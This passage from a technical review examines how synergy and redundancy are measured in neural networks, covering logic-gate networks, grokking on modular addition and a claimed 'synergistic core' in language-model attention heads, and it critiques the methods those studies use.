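Proca and colleagues also used the gate networks to test directly whether synergy is fragile. They scored each neuron by its average synergy with the other neurons in its layer, then silenced neurons one after another, starting with either the highest or the lowest scores. Accuracy fell more when they started with the most synergistic neurons, especially in the XOR networks. Dropout made networks more tolerant of losing neurons with low scores, but the XOR networks remained sensitive to losing the synergistic ones.

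This result is partly to be expected, because a pair's synergy under MMI equals the smaller of the two information losses from removing either neuron from the pair. A neuron can therefore score high by carrying information that its neighbours lack, even if that information can be read from the neuron alone. At the other extreme, a neuron that always outputs zero has no synergy with any other, and silencing it changes nothing. So the experiment shows that the network needs high-scoring neurons, but not that it needs them because of their synergy. A natural control would rank neurons by how much information each carries individually.

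Clauw and colleagues included a control of this kind. They trained 20 networks on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each to at least 96 per cent accuracy. In each layer, they looked for the group of neurons that had the lowest O-information when combined with the label. They tried every group of six neurons, then enlarged the best group one neuron at a time.

Silencing neurons may lower accuracy simply because the rest of the network then receives signals unlike any in its training. Clauw and colleagues instead reset the networks to their initial weights and retrained only the synergistic groups, with all other neurons frozen. Accuracy fell less than when they retrained random groups or neurons chosen for their individual information about the label, and those two alternatives did about equally well.

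Individual information therefore does not explain the advantage of the synergistic groups, but avoiding duplication might. A group with low O-information contains few neurons that duplicate each other, whereas the neurons with the most individual information may all carry the same information. Testing whether synergy helps beyond avoiding duplication would require comparing these groups with groups chosen for the most joint information about the label.

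### One task and several

Proca and colleagues also built their gates into Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional world. An agent stands with one pit in front of it and one behind, and has to choose the one that contains a reward. Objects around the agent represent the input bits (a wall for 0, a cardboard box for 1), and the gate's output determines which pit holds the reward. The agents learned by trial and error.

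Synergy increased when agents that had learned two-bit XOR went on to a three-bit version (p < 0.01), even though they never learned the new task perfectly. Agents that instead went on to two-bit XOR on longer platforms learned the new tasks, but their synergy did not increase significantly. Learning more tasks was therefore not enough to raise synergy, and the difference seems to be that three-bit XOR requires an additional input. The measurements cover only pairs, which excludes the three-way combination that defines three-bit XOR, so the increase must come from intermediate features to which two inputs or two neurons contribute.

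The third set of experiments used recurrent networks, whose hidden layer feeds back into itself and so can retain information over time. The networks performed decision tasks from NeuroGym, a collection based on neuroscience experiments. The network receives two stimuli through one of two input channels, which Proca and colleagues call modalities, and has to report which stimulus is stronger. In some tasks, the other channel also carries stimuli that the network has to ignore.

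Each network learned two tasks, either one after the other or mixed together. With mixed training, networks whose tasks used different channels had a larger share of synergy than those whose tasks used the same channel (p < 0.0001). Mixed training also produced more synergy than sequential training, but only when the channels differed. When they differed, the sequentially trained networks partly forgot their first task and were less accurate overall.

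Proca and colleagues interpret this as evidence that synergy supports the integration of modalities. But the network only has to select the right channel, using an additional input that indicates the current task, and none of the tasks requires it to combine the two channels in a single decision. Selecting a channel does combine information, though in a more limited sense than "integration" suggests.

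A more serious problem is that the target is a whole layer. If one neuron carries a bit from the first channel, another carries a bit from the second, and both bits reach that layer, they form a two-bit copy, and MMI counts half of the two bits as synergy. A network that handles both channels will tend to carry more unrelated signals than one that handles a single channel or has lost the ability to use the other, so it could show more synergy without combining any signals. The same explanation could apply to the agents that began to use a third input.

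Repeating the analysis with $I_{\min}$ doesn't rule this out. Proca and colleagues used only MMI for the decision tasks, reasoning that the two functions are very similar for Gaussian variables. A better test would be to apply BROJA or CCS to the same activations, since both assign zero synergy to the two-bit copy. If the difference between same-channel and different-channel networks remained, the case for integration would be much stronger.

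Proca and colleagues also suggest that synergy may increase because a small network has to fit more information into few neurons. The decision-task evidence comes from four tasks in six pairings, all learned by networks with ten hidden neurons. They tested larger layers only for the logic gates, so it is unclear whether a recurrent network with more neurons would show the same pattern. Riedl and Rosas nevertheless cite this work for the general statement that synergy increases as neural networks learn diverse tasks.

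### Representational complexity

Ehrlich and colleagues avoid the problem of a many-part target by using the correct class label, which also restricts the measurement to information relevant to the task. They decompose the information that all the neurons in a layer carry about the label. Each part of the decomposition, $\alpha$, has an amount of information $\Pi_\alpha$ and a number $m_\alpha$, the smallest number of neurons from which one can obtain that information. Representational complexity is the average of these numbers, weighted by the amount of information:

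$$C=\frac{1}{I(X_1,\ldots,X_n;Y)}\sum_\alpha \Pi_\alpha\, m_\alpha.$$

With two neurons, redundant and unique information require one neuron and synergy requires two, so

$$C=1+\frac{\text{Syn}}{I(X_1,X_2;Y)}.$$

A copied bit has a complexity of 1, and XOR has a complexity of 2 if no part is negative. The AND gate's complexity ranges from 1.23 to 1.62, depending on how much of its information one counts as redundant.

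The same information can have different complexities in different codes. Ehrlich and colleagues consider four equally likely labels and four on/off neurons. If each neuron switches on for one label (a one-hot code), the complexity is 1. If two neurons hold copies of one binary digit of the label and the other two hold copies of the second digit, it is 1.21. If the four neurons use all their joint patterns to represent 16 labels, it is 1.67.

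The value of 1.21 comes from the shared-exclusions function, which assigns 0.415 bits of synergy to the two-bit copy. For two neurons that each hold one digit, the same function again gives 1.21, while MMI would give 1.5 and BROJA would give 1. The value also depends on the number of activation levels. Ehrlich and colleagues calculate a complexity of 1.89 when each of two neurons has eight levels and the label depends on whether exactly one of them is in its upper half. The same XOR relationship gives only 1.42 with two on/off neurons, because the shared-exclusions function then assigns XOR a large negative redundancy. Values from networks with different numbers of levels are therefore not directly comparable.

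A code can also have a complexity of 1 even when no single neuron chosen in advance is enough to identify the class. In a one-hot code for ten equally likely classes, such a neuron carries only 0.47 of the 3.32 bits about the class. The complexity is still 1 because each class has one neuron that identifies it.

### Complexity from layer to layer

To apply the measure, Ehrlich and colleagues trained networks whose activations could take only eight values, so the calculation uses the resolution at which the network operates. Their MNIST networks had three hidden layers of five neurons each and recognised about 95 per cent of unseen digits. Across 20 training runs, complexity was lower in each successive layer and fell during training.

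They found the same ordering in the last two hidden layers of ten networks trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Complexity in those layers ended close to its minimum of 1. These networks classified 99.9 per cent of their training images correctly, but only 69 per cent of unseen ones.

Resemblance to the one-hot output, which has a complexity of 1, can explain at most part of the hidden layers' low complexity. Ehrlich and colleagues tested this explanation with MNIST networks that had to give the digit in binary code, which has a complexity of 1.46. Complexity in the hidden layers still fell below that value.

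The images used in the calculation also affect the result. Five neurons with eight levels each have 32,768 possible joint patterns, about one for every two of the 60,000 training images, so what a pattern appears to mean may depend on the particular images that produced it. Ehrlich and colleagues calculated their main results on the training images. Complexity followed the same general trend on test images, but late in training it was consistently higher than on the training images.

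The decrease from layer to layer is less certain than these checks suggest, because it did not appear under two other measures. One counts the dimensions in which the activations vary and ignores the label. The other, by Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2021), averages over all groups of neurons of a given size to find how much each additional neuron reduces uncertainty about the label. It gives the ten-class one-hot code a complexity of 4.4 instead of 1, because most neurons in that code reveal little about any particular image. Whether later layers count as simpler therefore depends partly on whether complexity means the number of neurons that are enough to identify the label or the number that would have to be checked if they were chosen at random.

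Clauw and colleagues report what looks like the opposite trend, with redundancy dominating the first layer and synergy the last. They suggest that early neurons detect shared features such as edges, while later ones specialise. They note that their result seems to contradict an earlier finding of redundancy in the last layers.

The two trends are compatible because O-information is not measured relative to a target. Three neurons that copy one bit unrelated to the digit raise O-information by 1, but they contribute nothing to representational complexity. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so neurons close to the input may share a great deal of information that is irrelevant to the label. The high redundancy that Clauw and colleagues found in the first layer may partly reflect this. Their method also requires the label to be a number, and if the label is entered as a digit from 0 to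 9, the calculation assumes an order that the classes do not have.

Proca and colleagues found the most synergy between the input and the first layer, in both the gate networks and the Animal-AI agents. This resembles the trend that Ehrlich and colleagues report, although Proca and colleagues use the next layer as the target instead of the label. They call their comparisons between layers preliminary because they did not control for differences in layer size.

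### Wider layers

A full decomposition is impractical beyond five neurons, so Ehrlich and colleagues tried two ways of measuring complexity in a layer of ten. The first was subsampling, or decomposing the information in five randomly chosen neurons. Complexity again fell during training, but it varied a lot from sample to sample.

Subsampling neurons can make the measured complexity of a layer too low or too high. A sample of five neurons can't reveal synergy that involves six or more. It can also show synergy that isn't needed to determine the label from the full layer. For example, two sampled neurons may determine the label only through their XOR, while a neuron outside the sample carries the label directly. A subsample therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the complexity of the whole layer, and Ehrlich and colleagues reject the method as unsuitable.

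They prefer coarse-graining, which merges neurons into groups and treats each group as one source. If each group contains $d$ neurons, they prove that

$$C_{\text{groups}}\le C\le d\,C_{\text{groups}}.$$

Merging ten neurons into five pairs gives the layer's complexity to within a factor of two. If the pairs give 1.2, the true value lies between 1.2 and 2.4. For a layer of 1,000 neurons merged into five groups of 200, the factor is 200, so the limits are too wide to be of practical use.

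*Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) later removed one of the technical restrictions by providing a formula and an estimation method for variables that are not limited to a few levels. An ordinary deterministic network would still need some added noise.

Riedl and Rosas also cite later applications to diffusion transformers, which generate images from text, and to large networks through subsampling. In the diffusion transformers, synergy between parts of a prompt was associated with images that combine several elements. Ehrlich and colleagues' objection still applies to the subsampled networks.

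## How do synergy and redundancy change while a network learns?

Researchers who measured synergy and redundancy repeatedly during training have given accounts that seem to disagree. Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017), in *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models*, found that redundancy gives way to unique information while synergy grows throughout. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, found that synergy peaks shortly before a network suddenly improves on unseen examples. Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*, describe learning as a move from synergy to redundancy. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different variables. (Researchers have also analysed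 saved training checkpoints of Pythia-1B, a language model.)

### From shared to specialised neurons

Tax and colleagues trained 100 restricted Boltzmann machines on the MNIST digits. Each has a visible layer, which holds the image and its label, and a hidden layer. It learns how probable each combination of image and label is, so it can generate images as well as classify them. Its hidden neurons switch on or off at random, with probabilities that depend on the visible layer, so each neuron carries a finite amount of information without binning or added noise.

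Each network had 20 hidden neurons. Tax and colleagues used $I_{\min}$ at successive points in training to decompose the information that pairs of neurons carry about the digit. They subtracted the average from shuffled data and averaged the results over pairs. Redundancy was the largest part at first, but unique information later overtook it. Synergy and the total information in a pair rose steadily through both phases.

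Two simpler measurements fit this account. The mutual information between neurons peaked partway through training and then fell to nearly zero, so neurons that had behaved alike became almost independent. The information each neuron carried on its own about the digit rose at first. It then kept rising in about half the neurons and fell back to low values in the rest, even though the network's error kept falling. Tax and colleagues have no firm explanation for this split, but they suggest that training may have got stuck in a local minimum, or that the neurons that lost information had come to contribute through synergy.

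Tax and colleagues report the same qualitative pattern with BROJA and CCS, which assign no synergy to the two-bit copy, so the copy does not seem to explain these results. Their finding of rising synergy is therefore more robust than most in this field, but it comes from very small networks that still misclassified about a fifth of the digits.

The same study also examined how many neurons must be read together to find synergy, but only in fully trained networks. It calculated the share of information available only from the whole group, for groups of 2, 5, 10 and 12 neurons in networks with 20 to 500 hidden neurons. The larger the group, the larger the network in which this share was highest, so bigger networks seem to spread information over bigger groups. The measurements during training cover only pairs, so we don't know whether pairs become synergistic before larger groups do.

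### Grokking

The Boltzmann machines improved steadily, but in grokking a network reaches perfect accuracy on its training examples, does poorly on unseen ones for a long time, and then abruptly gets those right too. A standard demonstration is addition modulo 97, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 96 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. The effect can depend on small differences in the amount of data. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), training on 45 per cent of the possible sums produced a clear delayed jump, while training on 40 per cent never led to perfect accuracy on the rest.

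Clauw and colleagues also trained on 40 per cent of the sums. Their networks did grok, so the threshold must depend on the network and the training method. They trained five networks per setting, each with one hidden layer of 250 neurons. They mainly varied weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step. The jump came sooner and was sharper with stronger decay.

Searching every group that 250 neurons can form is infeasible, so Clauw and colleagues merged neurons with similar activations into ten clusters and treated each cluster as one variable. They calculated the O-information of all 1,013 sets of two to ten clusters. They used the highest value as their measure of redundancy and the lowest, with its sign reversed, as their measure of synergy. Unlike their earlier search, this one leaves out the correct answer, so it measures how the clusters depend on one another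 but not what information they carry about the sum.

With weak weight decay, they distinguish five phases:

| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy | Unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | low | high | no change reported |
| Emergence | rises | falls | loss (prediction error) peaks |
| Divergence | falls | falls | small peak in loss |
| Delayed emergence | rises | rises | no change reported |
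| Decoupling | falls | rises | accuracy rises |

Stronger decay removed the third and fourth phases. Synergy rose to a single, larger peak, and decoupling followed immediately. In both settings, synergy peaked before accuracy on unseen sums improved. As accuracy improved, synergy fell and redundancy rose. Clauw and colleagues suggest that the network first combines features into a general solution and then removes unnecessary interactions.

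Clauw and colleagues also propose that an early synergy peak could predict grokking, because networks with weight decay of 10 or 50 had lower synergy and never grokked. These settings are extreme. They trained the networks with AdamW, which in its usual implementation would remove 30 per cent of every weight at each step with a decay of 10 at their learning rate, and subtract more than the whole weight with a decay of 50. Such networks may hardly learn at all, in which case their low synergy only shows that training failed. A comparison with networks that memorise the training sums but never generalise would be more informative. Clauw and colleagues say that the prediction needs more models and statistical tests.

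A further experiment retrained the most synergistic clusters alone, with all other neurons set to zero. With stronger decay, this smaller network grokked in fewer steps than the original. But in the networks with a clear synergy peak, the neurons outside the synergistic clusters did not do much worse when retrained alone. These results only weakly support the claim that synergy causes generalisation, and the experiment did not compare the clusters with random groups of the same size.

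### The most extreme of a thousand sets

Searching for the lowest and highest O-information makes the synergy and redundancy curves hard to interpret. O-information is always zero for two variables, so including the 45 pairs means the lowest value can't be above zero and the highest can't be below it. The other 968 sets push both values away from zero even if the clusters are unrelated, because every estimate contains some error and taking the extremes favors the largest errors. If the 968 estimates were independent and normally distributed around zero, the lowest would on average be about 3.2 standard deviations below zero. Because the sets overlap, the actual figure is smaller, but the effect remains.

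Estimation error may be small here, since the task supplies thousands of examples. A more serious problem is that extreme values also depend on how much the sets differ. If some sets become more synergistic and others more redundant while the average O-information stays constant, the lowest value falls and the highest rises, so both measures increase. This could explain the "delayed emergence" phase, in which synergy and redundancy rose together.

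Clauw and colleagues found that the most synergistic set grew as synergy rose. Some of the rise may come from the larger size, because O-information can take more extreme values in larger sets. For on/off variables, it can range from −1 to 1 bit in a set of three, but from −8 to 8 bits in a set of ten.

They then scaled both measures to run from 0 to 1. The usual method assigns 0 to the smallest value during training and 1 to the largest, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 bits looks the same as a rise from 1 to 20 bits. Curves scaled this way show when each measure peaks, but not how large the peak is or whether synergy ever exceeds redundancy. Even the curves for a network with nothing but noise would reach 1 at some point.

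Riedl and Rosas recommend reporting the range across subsets, comparing large systems with a random baseline of the same size, and giving both the total strength of the dependence and the balance. Clauw and colleagues report no such baseline. One could create it by shuffling each cluster's values separately at every checkpoint and repeating the whole search on the shuffled data. One could also choose the winning set using half the examples and measure it on the other half. The timing of the synergy peak is still worth taking seriously, because the peak came before the jump under both levels of weight decay, but it could be a peak in the variety or size of the sets.

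### Hidden neurons and output scores

Pomarico and colleagues studied a tensor network, a type of model that comes from quantum physics but can run on an ordinary computer. Their model multiplies a chain of small arrays of numbers, one for each input feature, to produce a score for each class. Training sweeps back and forth along the chain. They trained one version to distinguish dresses, sneakers and bags in Fashion-MNIST images shrunk to 6 by 6 pixels, and another to distinguish cropland, olive trees and grapevines in satellite data.

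Pomarico and colleagues calculated the O-information of the three output scores. In both tasks it was strongly negative at the random start. For the clothing images, it became positive around the eighth or ninth sweep, as accuracy improved. For the satellite data it stayed negative, and accuracy on unseen examples was poor, at about 28 to 50 per cent depending on the class. They conclude that redundancy among the outputs is a sign of successful learning.

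This is consistent with the results on modular addition, which concern hidden neurons, because hidden neurons and outputs can have O-information of opposite signs in the same network. For example, suppose three classes are equally common, and each output is exactly 1 for its own class and 0 for the others. The three outputs then have an O-information of −0.415 bits. If two hidden neurons copy each output, those six hidden neurons have an O-information of +2.34 bits.

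The example also casts doubt on the link between redundant outputs and successful learning, because a perfect classifier's outputs have negative O-information here. If all three scores depended only on whether the image showed a sneaker, their O-information would be +0.918 bits. The clothing model recognised about 90 per cent of unseen sneakers but fewer than 10 per cent of unseen bags, so its O-information may have been positive because its scores depended heavily on one distinction. Real scores vary continuously, so both calculated values are idealised, but they show that redundant outputs need not mean good generalisation.

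The change in the clothing model is not grokking in the usual sense, although Pomarico and colleagues call it that. The model's overall training accuracy levelled off near 70 per cent, so it never went through a period of perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy.

### The redundancy-to-synergy conjecture

Riedl and Rosas conjecture that grokking is an abrupt shift from redundancy to synergy. They note that training changes each weight in whatever direction reduces the error. Small changes to an input's weights help immediately if that input is informative on its own, but if the answer depends on a combination of inputs, as in parity, changing one weight helps very little until the others are in place. They therefore expect a network to rely on redundant representations while it memorises, and to become synergistic when it finds a coordinated solution that generalises.

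They propose testing whether the O-information of the hidden layer changes from positive to negative during the jump in test accuracy, and whether penalising synergy during training delays the jump, as the conjecture predicts. A smooth drift in O-information alongside training accuracy would count against the conjecture. Clauw and colleagues suggest a similar intervention, switching off synergistic groups during training, but have not carried it out.

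Riedl and Rosas cite the modular-addition results as partial support. Redundancy was high at first and fell as synergy rose, but this happened before the jump. During the jump, both measures moved in the opposite direction from what was predicted. The published curves also cannot show the predicted change of sign, because they track two separately scaled extremes instead of one O-information value for the layer.

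The other two studies have little bearing on the conjecture. In the Boltzmann machines, redundancy also came first, but unique information replaced it as the largest part, and there was no delayed jump. The clothing model moved from synergy to redundancy, but this shift was in its outputs, and the model showed no grokking.

The argument for the conjecture also has a gap. Over all possible sums in modular addition, either number alone provides no information about the answer, while the two together provide all 6.6 bits. In a training set containing 40 per cent of the sums, knowing one number narrows the answer from 97 possibilities to about 39, which provides only 1.3 bits. A network must therefore combine its inputs even to memorise the training sums. Once it has computed an answer, it can copy that answer across many neurons, which makes the hidden layer's O-information more positive. A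 task can thus require synergy between inputs without producing synergy among hidden neurons. To separate the two, researchers would have to measure both the neurons' synergy about the correct answer and their dependence on one another, in networks that grok and in networks that only memorise.

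## Do language models have a synergistic core?

A large language model has too many parts for a full decomposition, so researchers have looked for synergy between pairs of attention heads. Riedl and Rosas describe a January 2026 study, co-written by Rosas, that reports a "synergistic core" in the middle layers of several models. Heads near the input and output are mostly redundant by comparison. Rosas and colleagues see the same arrangement in the human brain, and suggest that synergistic processing is a fundamental property of intelligence.

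The pattern across layers appeared in all four model families the team compared. But heads that never combine information could produce the same pattern, at least under the redundancy function the team seems to have used.

### A method from brain imaging

The procedure comes from Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2022), in *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*. They used brain scans of 100 people at rest, divided each brain into 232 regions, and applied ΦID to the activity of every pair of regions. They kept two of the sixteen terms, synergy-to-synergy to measure synergy and redundancy-to-redundancy to measure redundancy. For each region, they summed each measure over its pairs with all the other regions. They then ranked the regions by synergy and again by redundancy, and subtracted each region's redundancy rank from its synergy rank.

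Regions that handle sensation and movement tended to rank higher for redundancy. Regions in the default mode and fronto-parietal networks, which are active in complex tasks that draw on many kinds of information, ranked higher for synergy. Luppi and colleagues compared this map with thousands of published brain-imaging studies and found that the more redundant regions were associated with vision, hearing and motion, and the more synergistic regions with social cognition, memory and cognitive control.

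The 2026 team (which includes Luppi and Mediano as well as Rosas) adapted the procedure to language models:

1. They wrote 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories: correcting grammar, labelling parts of speech, simple arithmetic, common sense, abstract and creative thinking, and emotional and social understanding. One asks how many apples are left after giving some away, and another asks for a poem about a desert journey.
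2. The model generated a 100-token response to each prompt. At every token, the team recorded the L2 norm of each head's output, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each head thus became a series of 100 numbers.
3. They applied ΦID to every pair of series, treating each generated token as one step in time.
4. They averaged each head's synergy and redundancy over all its partners, ranked the heads on each, and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank.

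One of the models, DeepSeek V2 Lite, contains experts, and there the team used the experts as the parts instead of the heads.

### The pattern across layers

The rank difference is low in the early layers, rises in the middle and falls again towards the output. The team found this pattern in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 using heads, and in DeepSeek V2 Lite using experts. Riedl and Rosas conclude that the core is "a general property of trained transformers", the type of network these models are built on. Four families of openly available text models, all released in 2024 or 2025, are a narrow basis for that claim.

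The team also examined Pythia-1B, a small language model whose developers saved copies throughout training. The inverted U was missing early in training and appeared later, so the arrangement of layers alone doesn't produce it. The team predicts that the human core likewise develops after birth instead of being innate, and cites preliminary evidence from infants.

A further comparison treats the heads as a network. Each head is a node, and the synergy between two heads is the strength of the link between them. A second network uses redundancy for its links. The team compared the two networks' global efficiency, which for $n$ nodes is

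$$E=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{1}{d_{ij}},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the length of the shortest route between nodes $i$ and $j$, and stronger links count as shorter. They also compared modularity, which is high when a network divides into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. The synergy network was more efficient and the redundancy network more modular, as Luppi and colleagues had found in the brain.

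Efficiency depends on the strength of the links as well as their arrangement. Doubling the strength of every link halves the length of every route, which doubles efficiency. Luppi and colleagues attribute the efficiency of the brain's synergy network to the strength of its links.

### Relative ranks

A difference of ranks can't show that a model is synergistic overall. Both rankings use the same numbers from 1 to $n$, so the differences always add up to zero. Unless the two rankings are identical, some heads will have positive differences and others negative ones, however little synergy the network contains. Even a network with random weights will have "synergistic" heads. In Pythia-1B, training changed where these heads were.

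Luppi and colleagues acknowledge that a positive value on their own map doesn't necessarily mean a region has more synergy than redundancy, only that its balance leans towards synergy relative to the rest of the brain. The 2026 team is less careful in its discussion, describing some parts of both brains and language models as dominated by synergy and others by redundancy.

Luppi and colleagues made an absolute comparison between humans and macaques by dividing the synergy of each pair of brain regions by all the information the pair's present state carried about its next state. Synergy made up a larger share in humans, while the share of redundancy was about the same in both species. Similar figures for each layer of a language model, or for models of different sizes, would help show how much synergy there is, which ranks cannot do.

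### What a head's norm leaves out

An attention head's output is a vector with a length and a direction, and the norm keeps only the length. A head that retrieves "Paris" for one question and "Rome" for another could have the same norm both times. The measured synergy therefore reflects the size of the heads' outputs and may miss how their contents combine. The team calls the norm a simplification and suggests that measures sensitive to direction could reveal more about what the heads integrate.

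The norm is also an imperfect measure of how strongly a head responds. A head's output is a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens it attends to. If it spreads its attention over many different tokens, those vectors partly cancel and the norm shrinks. The team also measures the output before the model applies the weights that determine its effect on later layers, so two heads with equal norms can differ greatly in how much they affect those layers.

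Experts raise a different problem, because the ones the router doesn't select for a token produce no output. If a missing output counts as zero, an expert's series mostly shows when the router selected it. Synergy measured between two experts could then reflect the router's choices more than what the experts compute.

### Generated tokens as time

Brain activity has a natural order in time, but the team acknowledges that a language model allows several definitions of time. They chose one step per generated token. Much of a transformer's computation happens within a single step, as each layer passes its results to the next, so ΦID doesn't track that flow.

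A head can influence how the model processes the next token in two ways. Heads in higher layers can attend to what it contributed at the current token, and the chosen word feeds into every layer at the next step. But a head can affect the next state of another head in the same layer only through the generated text. When the joint state of two such heads predicts their next state, the most likely reason is that both are responding to the same text.

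Neuroskeptic (2020) raised a similar objection to an early version of the brain study in *The "Synergistic Core" of the Human Brain?*. Two regions could appear synergistic without sending each other any signals if both received input from other regions that were interacting. Neuroskeptic suggested analysing more than two regions at once to find which ones cause the effect.

### Pairs of heads and missing layers

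Pairwise measurements can miss synergy among three or more parts. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge this limit and say the results reflect how dense pairwise synergy is. In brain data, *Multivariate information theory uncovers synergistic subsystems of the human cerebral cortex* used O-information to find synergistic groups of regions that ordinary pairwise connectivity does not reveal. A core defined by larger groups of attention heads might be in a different place.

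The heads are also only part of each layer. After attention, a layer passes each token through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons. MLPs hold a large share of the model's weights and may store much of its factual knowledge. The team left them out and lists this as a limitation. The shape of the core depends on which parts are measured. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a later study of a Qwen 3 model, found that MLPs alone gave a gradual shift towards synergy with depth, and that adding attention produced a sharper peak in the middle.

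### Thirty heads that combine nothing

The most serious problem is the two-bit copy, to which MMI assigns 2 bits of synergy-to-synergy. The problem extends to signals that are only partly predictable. If two unrelated heads have norms that carry $a$ and $b$ bits about their own next values, MMI gives

$$\text{Syn}\to\text{Syn}=2\min(a,b),\qquad \text{Red}\to\text{Red}=0.$$

Two heads whose norms follow exactly the same signal give the opposite result, with $a$ bits of redundancy-to-redundancy and no synergy. So under MMI, a head can rank high in synergy by being predictable from its own past and different from the other heads.

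This is enough to create a core in a model whose heads do not interact. Suppose there are 30 heads. The ten early heads follow one signal, the ten late heads follow another, and each of the ten middle heads follows a signal of its own. All twelve signals are independent and Gaussian, and successive values of each have a correlation of 0.5. Each head carries 0.208 bits about its own next value. Two heads with different signals have 0.415 bits of synergy, and two heads with the same signal have 0.208 bits of redundancy.

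| Heads | Average synergy (bits) | Average redundancy (bits) | Average rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 early | 0.286 | 0.064 | −10 |
| 10 middle | 0.415 | 0 | +20 |
| 10 late | 0.286 | 0.064 | −10 |

The rank difference forms an inverted U from early to late heads. The early and late heads rank as "redundant" even though their measured synergy is more than four times their redundancy.

The example also reproduces the network comparison, even though no head in it combines anything with any other head. The redundancy network consists of two separate groups and ten isolated heads, which gives it a modularity of 0.5. The synergy network links every pair of heads that carry different signals, so no division into groups has a modularity above zero. If the length of a link is the inverse of its strength, the synergy network is almost nine times as efficient as the redundancy network.

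Whether real models resemble this example would have to be tested. Only the ordering of the heads affects the ranks, so the norms of the early and late heads wouldn't have to match exactly, only move together more than those of the middle heads. They might do so for at least two reasons. The team describes early layers as building up words from tokens and late layers as preparing the next token, so heads in both places may respond to the same features of the text. The norms of heads that spread their attention widely could also drift together as the response grows longer.

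Any difference in output size between layers can't alone produce the pattern, because multiplying a whole series by a constant does not change its mutual information with anything. The pattern depends on how predictable each norm is from one token to the next and how closely the norms move together.

The Pythia-1B result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Before training, heads have not learned to respond to different things. If training gives the middle heads more varied roles, their norms will become less alike, and synergy as measured by MMI will rise. This would still be a real finding about how models are organised, but it would show specialisation, which can occur without integration.

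### Which redundancy function did the team use?

The study's methods section gives the formula for $I_{\min}$, but Riedl and Rosas report that the team used MMI. MMI seems more likely, because Rosas worked on the study and the team followed the approach of Luppi and colleagues, who used MMI. Zhang and colleagues, who measured heads in the same way, also write "$I_{\min}$" but define it with the formula for MMI. The methods section contains at least one other slip, since it labels information that goes from one part to both as redundancy-to-unique instead of unique-to-redundancy.

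The discrepancy hardly affects the main objection, because both functions assign synergy to the two-bit copy. A better check would be to repeat the analysis with CCS, under which the middle heads in the 30-head example would have no synergy. If the inverted U still appeared in the real models, that would be much better evidence of integration.

Another check, which needs no new redundancy function, would be to recalculate the ranks on a null model that pairs each head's series with other heads' series from different responses. If the middle heads were still the most synergistic by a similar margin, most of their synergy would have to come from something other than interaction.

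It would be even simpler to plot, for each layer, how well each head's norm predicts its own next value and how strongly it correlates with the other heads' norms. Luppi and colleagues assumed that their signals were Gaussian, in which case the correlations among the two present values and the two next values determine all sixteen terms of ΦID. If the language-model team made the same assumption, the plotted correlations might account for most of the pattern.

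### Comparing models with brains

Luppi and colleagues tested their map against three kinds of artificial data. For the first, they shuffled the synergy links between regions. For the second, they replaced the synergy ranks with random numbers that had the same negative correlation with redundancy. For the third, they altered each region's signal so that it stayed as predictable as before but was no longer correlated with the other regions' signals. None of the three reproduced the associations they had found between the map and other features of the cortex.

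So neither the redundancy ranks nor each region's predictability can explain the human results on its own. But the 30-head example depends on both together, and none of the three tests preserves both. Luppi and colleagues also report that regions with more closely correlated activity tended to have more redundancy and less synergy, as expected from the example. They repeated the analysis after reducing each signal to two values, high and low, which tests the Gaussian assumption but not the choice of MMI.

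The brain study has other evidence that the language-model study lacks. The synergistic regions expanded most in humans relative to chimpanzees, and they have a greater diversity of receptors for chemical signals (a rank correlation of 0.54). These associations suggest that the map captures something biologically meaningful, but they do not establish that it captures integration, because regions that do different things from their neighbours might show the same associations.

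Work on pruning seems to count against a synergistic core in language models, because researchers have removed or skipped middle layers with little loss on many tasks. The 2026 team replies that those tasks may not require much integration, and that the middle layers matter more for generalising to new problems. In support, they report that disabling the most synergistic heads did disproportionate damage, especially in mathematics. The two literatures also define "redundant" differently. In pruning, a part is redundant if the model works without it, whereas in ΦID it is redundant if its norm carries the same information as other norms, even if the model needs it.

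The resemblance to the brain may come from a similar layout rather than a general principle of intelligence. In both systems, many parts near the input and output respond to the same thing, while parts in the middle respond to different things. A measure that counts predictable but dissimilar signals as synergistic would show a core in both. Zhang and colleagues, who found a similar pattern in the middle layers, use the measure only to study computation and do not claim that language models and brains are biologically equivalent.

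## Does disturbing or retraining synergistic parts change what a model does?

The ranking behind the synergistic core comes from observing a model while it runs, so it can't show whether the model needs its most synergistic heads. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), who reported the core in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, also disabled, disturbed and retrained those heads. Disabling or disturbing them changed the models more than doing the same to randomly chosen heads. Retraining them gave an advantage under reinforcement learning but not under supervised training.

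These experiments are good evidence that the ranking identifies important heads. They are much weaker evidence that synergy makes those heads important, since the heads also tend to be in the middle layers and to behave differently from other heads.

### Removing heads and adding noise

The first experiment measured how far a model's predictions change as more of its heads are switched off. At each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If $p$ is the intact model's set of probabilities and $q$ is the damaged model's, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

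$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions, and large if the damaged model gives little probability to tokens that are likely under the intact model. For example, if the intact model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the damaged model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.53 bits.

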